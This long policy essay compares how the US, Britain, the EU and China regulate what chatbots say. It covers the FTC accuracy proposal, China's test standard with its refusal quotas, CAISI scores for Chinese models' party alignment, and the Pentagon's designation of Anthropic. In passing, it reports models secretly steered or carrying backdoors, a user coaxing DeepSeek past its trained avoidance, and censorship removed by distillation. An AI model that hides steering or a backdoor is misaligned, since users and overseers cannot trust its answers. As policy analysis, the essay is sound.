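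On 1 July 2026, nearly four months after Trump's deadline, the FTC tried to turn the objection into consumer law by proposing a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy And Preemption* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have led customers to expect that a model will try to answer accurately and do what users ask. In the FTC's view, a company therefore deceives customers if it secretly steers answers towards some other goal, such as correcting what it regards as historical injustice. Honest errors wouldn't count as deception, and a company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what customers expect.

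The FTC (2026) added that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already repealed its law. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, finds no meaningful argument in the proposal for overriding state laws, but finds a fairly aggressive theory of the FTC's own power over models.

The FTC's proposal goes well beyond government purchasing. In July 2025 Trump wrote that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work when companies sell them to private customers. A year later, the FTC was proposing to investigate ideological distortion in models that companies sell to anyone. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government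 "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth".

The FTC can reply that it would punish only deception. If a company promises neutral answers but secretly instructs its model to favor one party, customers have a real complaint, and the government can act on it without deciding which political views are true. But the deception would be hard to prove. Models give different answers to the same question even without such instructions, and the FTC has no test that separates an honest mistake from a deliberate one, as PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out. An investigator without internal documents would be tempted to infer deliberate steering from an answer he thinks is wrong. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 July, and the FTC had still not finalized it when PYMNTS's article was written.

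The proposal would let companies block material that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect, such as child sexual abuse imagery, and set limits to prevent cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026). A filter for questions about nerve agents doesn't clearly fit either category, because it may block some lawful chemistry. But a refusal that the company openly announces would be unlikely to deceive anyone.

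The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organization, told the FTC that only some uses of AI are protected speech or editorial activity. That distinction would also help in Colorado. A model can produce both an essay on affirmative action and a score used to decide who gets a mortgage, but the score works as a decision about a person, and governments have regulated such decisions for decades.

### A proposed ban on federal coercion

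In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law, *National Policy Framework Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The fourth part, on censorship, recommends that Congress prevent the federal government from coercing technology companies, including AI providers, to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". It also recommends that Congress give Americans an effective way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate what information the platform provides.

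The proposed right to redress could matter more than the ban, because users who lose access to information have more reason to complain than a company that depends on federal contracts or permits. Such a company may prefer to give in to an official and keep quiet, which is how jawboning often works. But users can only complain about pressure they know about, and the framework doesn't recommend that agencies disclose their requests to AI companies. It also doesn't explain what an effective remedy would be, so Congress would have to choose between, for example, damages and a court order.

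The ban covers only coercion with a partisan or ideological purpose, so an official who wanted a chatbot to stop discussing a protest could try to avoid it by claiming that his concern was public order. The redress proposal has no such limit on motive.

The White House does want Congress to make companies moderate some content to protect minors, a purpose that few people would call partisan. Under the first part of the framework, AI services likely to attract minors would need some form of age check and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Parents would get tools to manage what their children see. If a 14-year-old asks for methods of self-harm, a chatbot that complies with such a law might refuse or direct the child to sources of help.

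The two parts are compatible as written. They could conflict if a future Congress or agency decided that a disputed political subject was harmful to children. The White House seems to have seen this problem, because in the same list it warns Congress against "ambiguous standards about permissible content".

The framework would also let states keep enforcing general laws against child sexual abuse material when AI generates it, while stopping them from regulating AI development. A case in Minnesota shows how hard that division may be to apply. The state banned AI tools that "nudify" people by adding realistic intimate parts to an image, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, and the Justice Department supported its challenge (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September, the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI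 had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The refusal therefore doesn't settle whether the ban violates free speech. xAI has appealed.

### Is a buyer's neutrality condition content control?

The procurement order and the fourth part of the framework are difficult to reconcile, although they come from the same White House. The order allows an agency to end a contract because it considers a model's answers ideological, but under the framework, agencies should not make AI companies change their content for ideological reasons.

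Supporters of the order can argue that the government, like any customer, is entitled to choose what it buys. A tax authority buying a chatbot must be able to ask for accurate answers and no campaigning, as it could with a printed leaflet. A vendor that dislikes the terms can decline the contract, or sell one version to the government and another to the public. The option to comply through disclosure makes the condition milder still.

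Critics can answer that training a separate model is expensive, so a company will probably adjust the one it sells to everyone. The order also names only one ideology, so a vendor who wants to keep a contract knows which kind of slant will attract attention. It may make its model avoid the subject of systemic racism altogether, because nobody will cancel a contract over an omission. If a contract is cancelled, the vendor must pay for the removal, which gives it a further reason to be cautious.

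In a 2013 case about grants to fight HIV, the US Supreme Court held that the government may define the programme it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that programme. By analogy, an agency can specify how its own chatbot answers, but it would have a much weaker legal case for cancelling a contract because of what the vendor's public chatbot said.

The neutrality condition is a form of content control because it affects which lawful expression a model will produce. It isn't censorship as long as it applies only to the product the agency buys and the vendor can satisfy it through disclosure. The risk of censorship comes from its effect on the public version of the model, and above all from the FTC's plan to apply a similar idea to the whole market. The order would have been more even-handed without the phrase "such as DEI". OMB made a small improvement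 by omitting those words when it restated the principle, but the order still contains them.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties on services where users can see one another's content, on search services, and on services that publish pornography. It doesn't require AI systems to be politically neutral. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

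Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 how the Online Safety Act applies to generative AI. If a user posts an AI-generated picture on a social network, the network has the same duties as for a photograph. The Act also covers sites where people create chatbots for others to use, and chatbots that search several websites for their answers. A tool that can generate pornography must have effective age checks. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for lacking them. The fine did not cover the undressing of people in images without their consent.

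That left out a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and doesn't produce pornography. The gap became a political problem in January 2026, after people used Grok on the social network X to undress women and children in photographs. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where the images were circulating, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service in the same way. In February the government announced that it would change the law to give all chatbot providers duties over illegal content.

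The UK Online Safety Act's duties to protect adults mainly concern material that is already criminal, because ministers dropped a plan to cover "legal but harmful" content before the Act was passed. The duties to protect children also cover some lawful material, including content that encourages self-harm or eating disorders. A chatbot's opinion on immigration is therefore normally outside the Act, unless it amounts to an offence such as stirring up racial hatred.

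Free-speech critics still have reason to object that a company must judge whether content is probably illegal without waiting for a court, and faces a large fine if it is too lenient. When a social network removes a lawful post, the author can complain, but a chatbot company can train its model to avoid the subject, and most users will never know what the answer would have been.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

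The European Union's Digital Services Act was also written mainly for services that carry other people's content. It relies on other EU and national laws to define illegal content. Online platforms must tell users why they removed or restricted a post and let them appeal. These protections work well for deleted posts, but it is less clear what they offer users when a chatbot refuses to write a post.

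The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content, harm to minors and negative effects on elections, civic discourse and fundamental rights. The law lists labelling realistic generated images, audio and video as one possible measure. These duties can cover a chatbot if a large platform builds it in or if it works as a search engine itself. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025.

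On 26 January 2026, the European Commission used these powers to open an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of sexually explicit manipulated images. The investigation concerned X's precautions across the whole service rather than whether a particular image broke the law, which would be a question for a prosecutor.

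The systemic risk provisions are the part of the law most open to political misuse, because an official who dislikes a lawful post can decide that it has a "negative effect" on civic discourse. Companies choose their own measures and must protect freedom of expression, among other rights, so the law doesn't prescribe opinions the way China's content rules do. But a company that wants to avoid an investigation may prefer a chatbot that says little about elections.

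### Separate bodies for content and dangerous capabilities

In Britain and the EU, the officials who enforce these content laws are mostly different from those who examine whether a model can help build weapons or escape control.

| Place | What AI systems say | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ofcom | AI Security Institute |
| European Union | European Commission and national regulators, under the Digital Services Act | The Commission's AI Office, under the AI Act |

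The separation is clearer in Britain. Ofcom is an independent regulator with legal powers, while the Institute depends on companies' cooperation. A minister would have to change the Institute's remit to have it grade chatbots' politics, and it still couldn't fine anyone. In the EU, the AI Office and the staff who enforce the Digital Services Act work in the same department of the Commission, but they are separate teams working under different laws.

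Separate bodies can also miss a problem that both could have helped with. The British Institute may test an image model before release but cannot stop the company from launching it. Ofcom can punish a service that fails to deal with illegal images, but usually only after people have seen them. Anneliese Dodds complained that the Institute's testing had not prevented Grok's sexualised images, but Parliament had assigned part of that job to Ofcom and the rest to no one.

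## How does China combine AI security with political control of content?

China puts political content on the same list of AI risks as discrimination, copyright and privacy, and companies test their chatbots for all of them. Britain and the European Union mostly assign chatbot content and dangerous capabilities to separate officials. China also has a national framework that covers weapons and loss of control over AI, so its system includes serious work on AI risks as well as censorship. American officials treat the political answers of Chinese models as a security matter, and in 2025 their testing center began publishing scores for those answers.

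### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and *guojia anquan* means national security. An official text about AI *anquan* may therefore concern faulty software, hackers or threats to the state, and readers have to work out which from the context.

Translators have the same difficulty with China's main technical standard for chatbots, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The Chinese drafters used "security" in their English title. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that translated the standard, mostly chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. But in the translation, a rule about separating the computers used for training from those that serve users appears under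 "Model Environment Security" in the main text and "Model Environment Safety" in an appendix. The Chinese phrase is almost certainly the same in both places, but an English reader could think these are two requirements.

CSET's reason doesn't fit the political parts of the standard well. A chatbot's criticism of the Communist Party isn't an accident in any ordinary sense, and it need not result from an attack. "Safety" and "security" are both correct translations, but they make the political rules sound like product testing and counter-espionage, respectively.

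In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Xingyu Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word associated with guarding people and premises, for security. Suppose a carmaker claims to have dealt with every known hazard in a self-driving car, and an attacker then installs a false software update that changes how the car detects objects. If the documents call both the hazards and the attack *anquan* problems, reviewers may ask for more hazard analysis without checking whether the update system can detect a forgery. Zhao would not rename existing laws and standards.

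This would help engineers, but it wouldn't separate hacking from dissent, because a government could call its response to either one *anbao*. Language is also only part of the explanation. English has separate words for safety and security, and British ministers still moved loss of control from one to the other.

### The 2023 rules and the list of 31 risks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The Washington Times (2025) calls this phrase a euphemism for supporting the ruling party's narratives. The measures also require providers to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property and privacy.

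Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an early draft of the security requirements as a supporting document for the measures, with more specific and practical instructions. A technical document followed in February 2024, and the current national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, and it supports their registration with the authorities. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

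The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, danger to health | 20 |
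| Failures in services with stricter requirements | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless medical information | 20 |

In a note on the 2024 forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET says that risks such as bias and copyright infringement are widely recognized internationally, but that the guidelines on questions about China's political system and history are specific to the country's censored internet.

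The first group in the current list mixes the two kinds. It includes promoting terrorism, which many governments act against. It also includes "harming the national image," which could describe an accurate answer about a famine, and "undermining national unity and social stability," which could cover a call for a strike. Because these items share a heading, an official can defend the whole group by citing terrorism.

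### What a provider has to pass

A provider starts with a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for the other three groups. The provider also needs at least 2,000 questions that might draw out a risky answer, plus 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The standard recommends the following checks.

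| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 with software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
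| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last check uses questions that a general chatbot should answer, which must cover China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A model fails if it refuses more than 15 of the 300 sampled questions, and its answers must not subvert state power or harm the national image. The test therefore pushes companies to train models to give approved answers, because a filter alone would only block responses.

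A model could meet the 90% pass mark while failing every question about one risk. Suppose a provider has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about that risk, and an assessor draws 1,000 at random. About 25 will concern the risk, so failing them all would lower the model's score by only 2.5 percentage points. On paper, a model could pass even if it always handled privacy badly, or always encouraged subversion. Officials would hardly accept a model that encouraged subversion, so the assessment is probably stricter on politics in practice than on paper.

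*Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, from the Swedish site Realtid, cites a July 2024 Axios report that Chinese authorities required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half concerned political ideology and criticism of the party. These figures predate the current standard, under whose minimums the first group could make up only a fifth of the 2,000 questions.

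Much of the rest of the standard is ordinary engineering and consumer protection. Providers must look for backdoors, check open-source code for weaknesses and watch for attacks hidden in user input. They need consent to train on personal information and must give users a convenient way to keep their conversations out of training. But providers must also detect people who repeatedly type "illegal or unhealthy" information and take measures such as suspending their service. A user can lose access because of the questions they ask, even if the model never gives a prohibited answer.

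CSET doubts how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given the competition between Chinese companies and how quickly they release models.

### Weapons and loss of control

The list of 31 risks does not explicitly mention help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of control. China addresses such dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 by TC260, the committee that prepared the chatbot standard. The framework warns that people could misuse AI systems to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that AI could escape human control, and includes preventing this among its principles.

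The framework is guidance and, unlike the chatbot standard, has no pass marks. So in these two documents, China gives companies a much more exact test for politically unwelcome answers than for catastrophic ones.

American tests of one Chinese model are consistent with this imbalance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved writing software to exploit a weakness. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. The Chinese standard covers services, but CAISI ran the model's weights on its own servers, so it would have missed any filters that Z.ai adds to its Chinese service. The results also come from a rival government. Even so, they suggest that a company can work under detailed content rules and still release a model with weak protection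 against misuse.

Chinese AI safety policy includes checks that are useful whoever requires them, such as checks for backdoors, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it all as censorship. The useful checks don't depend on the political ones, and they would still work if a Chinese regulator removed the check for "harming the national image".

### American scores for Chinese narratives

In September 2025, the US center CAISI released an evaluation that tested, among other things, how often Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The political part used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost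 Concerns*.

The center announced that the DeepSeek models had echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American ones, but the underlying percentages are less dramatic. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. DeepSeek's rate was therefore about double the American rate in English and roughly four to six times as high in Chinese. The center again ran the weights on its own machines, so the bias is in the model and will remain if an American company hosts it.

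In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. This time it used more questions and four languages, and gave each model a "CCP alignment score", the average share of the party's talking points that its answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, it scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Because the question set was larger, these scores aren't comparable with the September ones and don't show that Kimi was twice as biased as V3.1.

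Agreeing with a government and refusing to criticize it are different faults. The center describes its alignment score as a measure of censorship, but by the published definition, a model that refused every question would presumably agree with no talking points and get an excellent score. The score still suits Chinese models fairly well, because the Chinese standard pushes them towards answering.

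The result also depends on which narratives the center judges misleading. American models scored above zero, so some matches may be answers that anyone might give. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports that the center called the September results preliminary. Lutnick nevertheless used them to announce that "American AI dominates".

### What independent researchers found

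Independent tests confirm that Chinese models restrict political answers, but refusal rates vary widely with the questions. The Washington Times reported that when the security company Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek in January 2025, the model refused 85% of those on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. In the free-speech tests of October 2025, a later DeepSeek model answered 80% of controversial prompts. Many of those prompts covered subjects that matter far less to Beijing than the ones Promptfoo chose.

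The wording of a question also affects what a model will say. In the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025), a researcher got DeepSeek R1 to call Xi a dictator without any advanced trick. The model also wrote that China operates concentration camps in Xinjiang and that an invasion of Taiwan would probably fail. This is one person's experiment, but it shows that the model had learned these claims and that its training to avoid them was far from complete.

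Another approach is to avoid obviously sensitive questions. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) turned Chinese-language news articles into general questions without names, dates or places. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high on these questions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, and used software to rate the answers for state propaganda. DeepSeek-R1 produced more propaganda than o3-mini-high, especially in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. This is consistent with the language gap in the American government's tests.

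Refusal rates measure only part of the political control of content. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the research institute CEIAS, summarizes a study in which Chinese models that did answer gave shorter, less reliable responses that disputed the question's premise, left out key information or invented facts. CEIAS also describes research that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism. A tourist may not recognize a slogan in a travel answer, whereas a refusal at least makes it clear that something is missing.

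Researchers disagree about whether developers can remove the bias. The San Francisco company CTGT used distillation to train a new model on a DeepSeek model's answers. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer referred to "internment-type facilities". But the China Media Project found, in Lingua Sinica's *DeepSeek’s Democratic Deficit*, that even versions of DeepSeek advertised as uncensored still spread party disinformation about Taiwan. Testers for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* also consistently found that developers struggled to remove the influence from products built on Chinese models.

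These findings can all be true, because copying some of a model's answers into a new model is different from modifying the original. A developer who has removed a model's refusals should still test its answers, preferably in Chinese as well as English.

### Khanna's letter

In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that the US center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) cites the White House's AI Action Plan, which told the center to study Chinese models for agreement with party talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna asked whether the center would test future models for propaganda at all.

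The center's publications support his complaint. On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that covered capability and cost but had no political scores. The July report on GLM-5.2 also covered safeguards and resistance to agent hijacking, but had no political section. These omissions don't show whether the center had stopped testing for propaganda or only stopped publishing the results, and the phrase "as appropriate" gives Lutnick some room to defend either choice.

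Khanna's letter also repeats a wider claim that officials had blocked the center from publishing any model assessments. The Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times dates the order to stop to June, but the GLM-5.2 report and a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI carried out with the British institute, both appeared in July. The halt was therefore incomplete at first. AP reported in November that publication had stopped (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026), which may have been true of the autumn.

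The June order cannot explain why the political scores disappeared, because they were already missing on 1 May. The department had also held back results on a Chinese model before. An official who had led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in Just Security that the center tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. Commerce Department leaders then left the results unpublished for months.

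### Security work or content policing?

The argument for calling these tests security work is that a slant in a Chinese company's model may be state policy rather than the company's own view, and foreign users may not know they are exposed to it. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to follow the party's content rules. The Swedish study warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives through chatbots built on Chinese models without knowing where the models came from.

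According to CEPA, an American think tank on European policy, an Estonian report found that DeepSeek inserted China's official positions, unprompted, into answers about Russia's war in Ukraine. Its answer about the atrocities in Bucha, for example, included the statement that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue." Estonia borders Russia, so it has good reason to want to know what its citizens read about the war in the software they use.

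American legislators make a similar argument about dependence. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. In its joint report, the committee warns that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. On this view, a political test is one way to find out, before many companies depend on a product, whether a foreign government has shaped it.

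Critics can reply that officials are grading opinions. The center keeps a list of positions it considers misleading and marks a model down for agreeing with them. An American professor may lawfully hold the same view of Taiwan's status, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office for "communist political propaganda" before they could receive it. The Action Plan is also awkward here because it called for removing references to misinformation from NIST's risk framework but asked a NIST center to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models.

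Khanna considers the missing propaganda scores a gap in assessing the "safety" of Chinese AI, while the center's announcement called censorship a possible risk to national security. A Chinese official could use *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", for either concern, and also to defend the original restrictions.

The security answer is stronger as long as the government only measures models and publishes the scores. Users lose nothing, and they learn something the developer probably won't tell them. The critics' answer becomes stronger if an agency uses a score to ban a model or pressure a company into changing the model's answers, because the agency is then restricting lawful expression based on its own list of misleading opinions.

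The center could make the tests easier to defend by looking for signs of state control that don't depend on whose opinion is right. If a model gives different accounts of the same event in Chinese and English, or adds a government statement that nobody asked for, a reader can see the problem without trusting the center's view of Taiwan. The center could also publish the questions and put them to every major model. American models need the test too, since the Oversight Board found that one of them would write flyers against Donald Trump but not against Xi Jinping.

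## Can a security label be used to justify censorship?

A government can use a security label to punish or suppress speech, and a US federal judge found in August 2026 that Donald Trump's administration had done this to Anthropic. A month later, an appeals court rejected the company's free-speech claim against a closely related order, so the best-documented case is still in dispute. Much less evidence supports the older accusation that officials used AI safety and security work as a cover for censorship before Trump returned to office.

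### From a threat to a ban on speech

The argument that security labels lead to censorship has four steps. Officials declare that something threatens the nation. Because the threat sounds grave, courts, legislators and the public let them act with less scrutiny, for instance without holding a hearing or publishing their reasons. Officials then broaden the definition of a threat, since they often gain from doing so. Eventually the definition includes lawful speech, which officials can suppress with powers meant for something else.

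None of these steps guarantees the next. When Peter Kyle put "security" into the British institute's name in 2025, he also removed bias and freedom of speech from its list of subjects, so the new label covered fewer content issues than the old one. Anyone who makes the argument needs evidence for the last two steps, and a minister's use of the word "security" isn't enough.

The first two steps come from securitization theory, which the international-relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security*. To securitize an issue, a speaker, usually a political leader, claims that it threatens the existence of something people value and asks for permission to take exceptional measures outside normal politics. Buzan and his co-authors call this a securitizing move. It succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it.

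In securitization theory, three conditions help a warning gain acceptance. The warning follows a familiar plot, with an existential threat, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker has authority. The threat resembles things people already fear, such as tanks on a border. Loss of control over AI fits the plot unusually well because its strict definition includes a point of no return.

In this theory, leaders can securitize a real threat or an imaginary one, so showing that someone has securitized AI doesn't show that the danger is invented. Wæver still thought that governments should usually handle problems through ordinary politics, where opponents can argue back. Rita Floyd, a later theorist, argues that securitization can be morally right if the threat is real and the response is proportionate. Her test is more useful for AI because helping someone make a nerve agent is dangerous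 whatever one thinks of the people warning about it.

Thierry Balzacq objected that securitization theory is vague about who the audience is and what persuades it. Didier Bigo argued that security professionals do much of the securitizing through routines such as databases and risk profiles, without any dramatic speech. Lene Hansen pointed out that people who would be in danger if they spoke up cannot make a securitizing move. Bigo's criticism fits American AI policy well. When the Commerce Department's testing center stopped publishing its assessments in 2026, nobody asked the public to accept an emergency, and people learned of the change from a newspaper.

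### What Lutnick and Vance alleged

Howard Lutnick gave the Trump administration's version when he renamed that center in June 2025. The Department of Commerce quoted him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards", and in the next sentence he said the center would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick may have meant that some standards were real and others a pretext, but he didn't say which.

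JD Vance had made a fuller case at the Paris summit four months earlier. He promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. He contrasted stopping a predator from preying on a child online with stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government considers misinformation. He also attacked the burden the EU's Digital Services Act puts on American companies, and suggested that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules to keep out competitors.

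Vance's contrast is sound, and Kyle made nearly the same distinction that week when he kept child abuse imagery in the British institute's remit and left opinions out. But Vance also promised to block authoritarian states that use AI to create propaganda, so he too treated some content as a security matter.

Lutnick's wording doesn't fit the recent history of AI policy well. The documents that made misinformation and bias part of government AI work mostly classed them as safety issues, as Britain's did in 2023. Narrowing the remit to security was one way to remove those subjects. A complaint about broad definitions of safety would have been more accurate.

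Neither the British institute nor the original American one could legally order a company to remove lawful speech, so an accusation of censorship would have to be that they pressured companies to do it. A testing body has some leverage over a company that wants a good report or a quick release. Proof of such pressure would be something like an email in which an official asks a developer to change a model's lawful answer, and Lutnick's statement mentions no evidence of that kind.

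### What the House committee's documents showed

The House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority published evidence of pressure, but the strongest evidence concerned social media and books during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a May 2024 report, the committee reproduced internal company emails. A Facebook employee explained that the company had removed claims that the virus was man-made because the administration and others were pressing it to do more. Amazon stopped promoting some anti-vaccine books in March 2021 after White House officials complained about its search results.

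These emails are good evidence that officials pushed companies to limit lawful speech and that companies sometimes gave in. But the officials' justification was public health, and the companies weren't running chatbots.

An earlier report, from June 2023, describes something closer to what Lutnick alleged. It examined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Congress created to protect infrastructure such as power grids and voting systems. Around the 2020 election, the agency forwarded reports of false posts about voting to social media companies. Its director later described people's "cognitive infrastructure" as the most critical kind. The agency's definition of a threat had clearly grown from attacks on voting machines to include false statements about voting. But it told the companies that it wasn't asking them to remove anything, and they made their own decisions,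 so it is harder to establish that this was censorship.

In February 2024 the committee also criticized National Science Foundation grants for AI software that would help platforms find misinformation. One university team had told the foundation that its service would let platforms outsource the difficult job of censorship. That pitch reflects badly on the project, but paying for research is different from ordering a company to use it. The committee's December 2024 report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, was mainly a warning about what the government might do. It warned that officials could use rules and guidance on AI bias and misinformation to control the output of AI models.

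The committee called all these things censorship, from White House complaints to university grants. Moses, in *The Word Censorship Has An Actual Meaning*, argues that people confuse content moderation with censorship partly because platforms often moderate the political speech people care about most. Distinguishing the two makes the committee's best evidence look stronger, because a White House official demanding that a company make a book harder to find differs in kind from a researcher building a fact-checking tool.

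### The civil-liberties version

Civil-liberties lawyers start with what the government is doing now. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objects to secrecy and executive discretion. His objection concerns the second step, the loss of scrutiny, so he doesn't need to show that anyone has censored a chatbot.

The evidence for that step is strong. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes a secret testing framework and an informal line from the testing center to the White House. This evidence doesn't prove that officials have suppressed speech, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if they had. The lack of a known case is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the system were open.

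Jacob Mchangama's objection to blocking speech in advance applies whether or not a government calls the filter a security measure. Opinion polls suggest he is right not to focus on the label. FIRE describes a survey of 33 countries in which fewer than half of the people in each country supported letting AI generate content that might, for instance, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Neither example has much to do with national security, so a government may have public support for restricting what chatbots say even if it doesn't claim there is a security threat.

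In a May 2025 FIRE poll of Americans, 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. Even so, 41% said protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting political free speech, while 47% said free speech was more important.

### How Anthropic became a supply-chain risk

The clearest test of the argument began with a contract between Anthropic and the U.S. Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it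 asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably enough. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

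Both sides aired the dispute in public. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he would designate it a supply-chain risk unless it accepted the department's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of declaring the company essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

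The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. In a post about an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation, and declared that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal papers followed on 3 March.

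Emil Michael, who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, set out the department's reasons in a four-page document. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also argued that a manageable contract dispute had become a security threat, partly because Anthropic had insisted on its terms and partly because it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after signing the document, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

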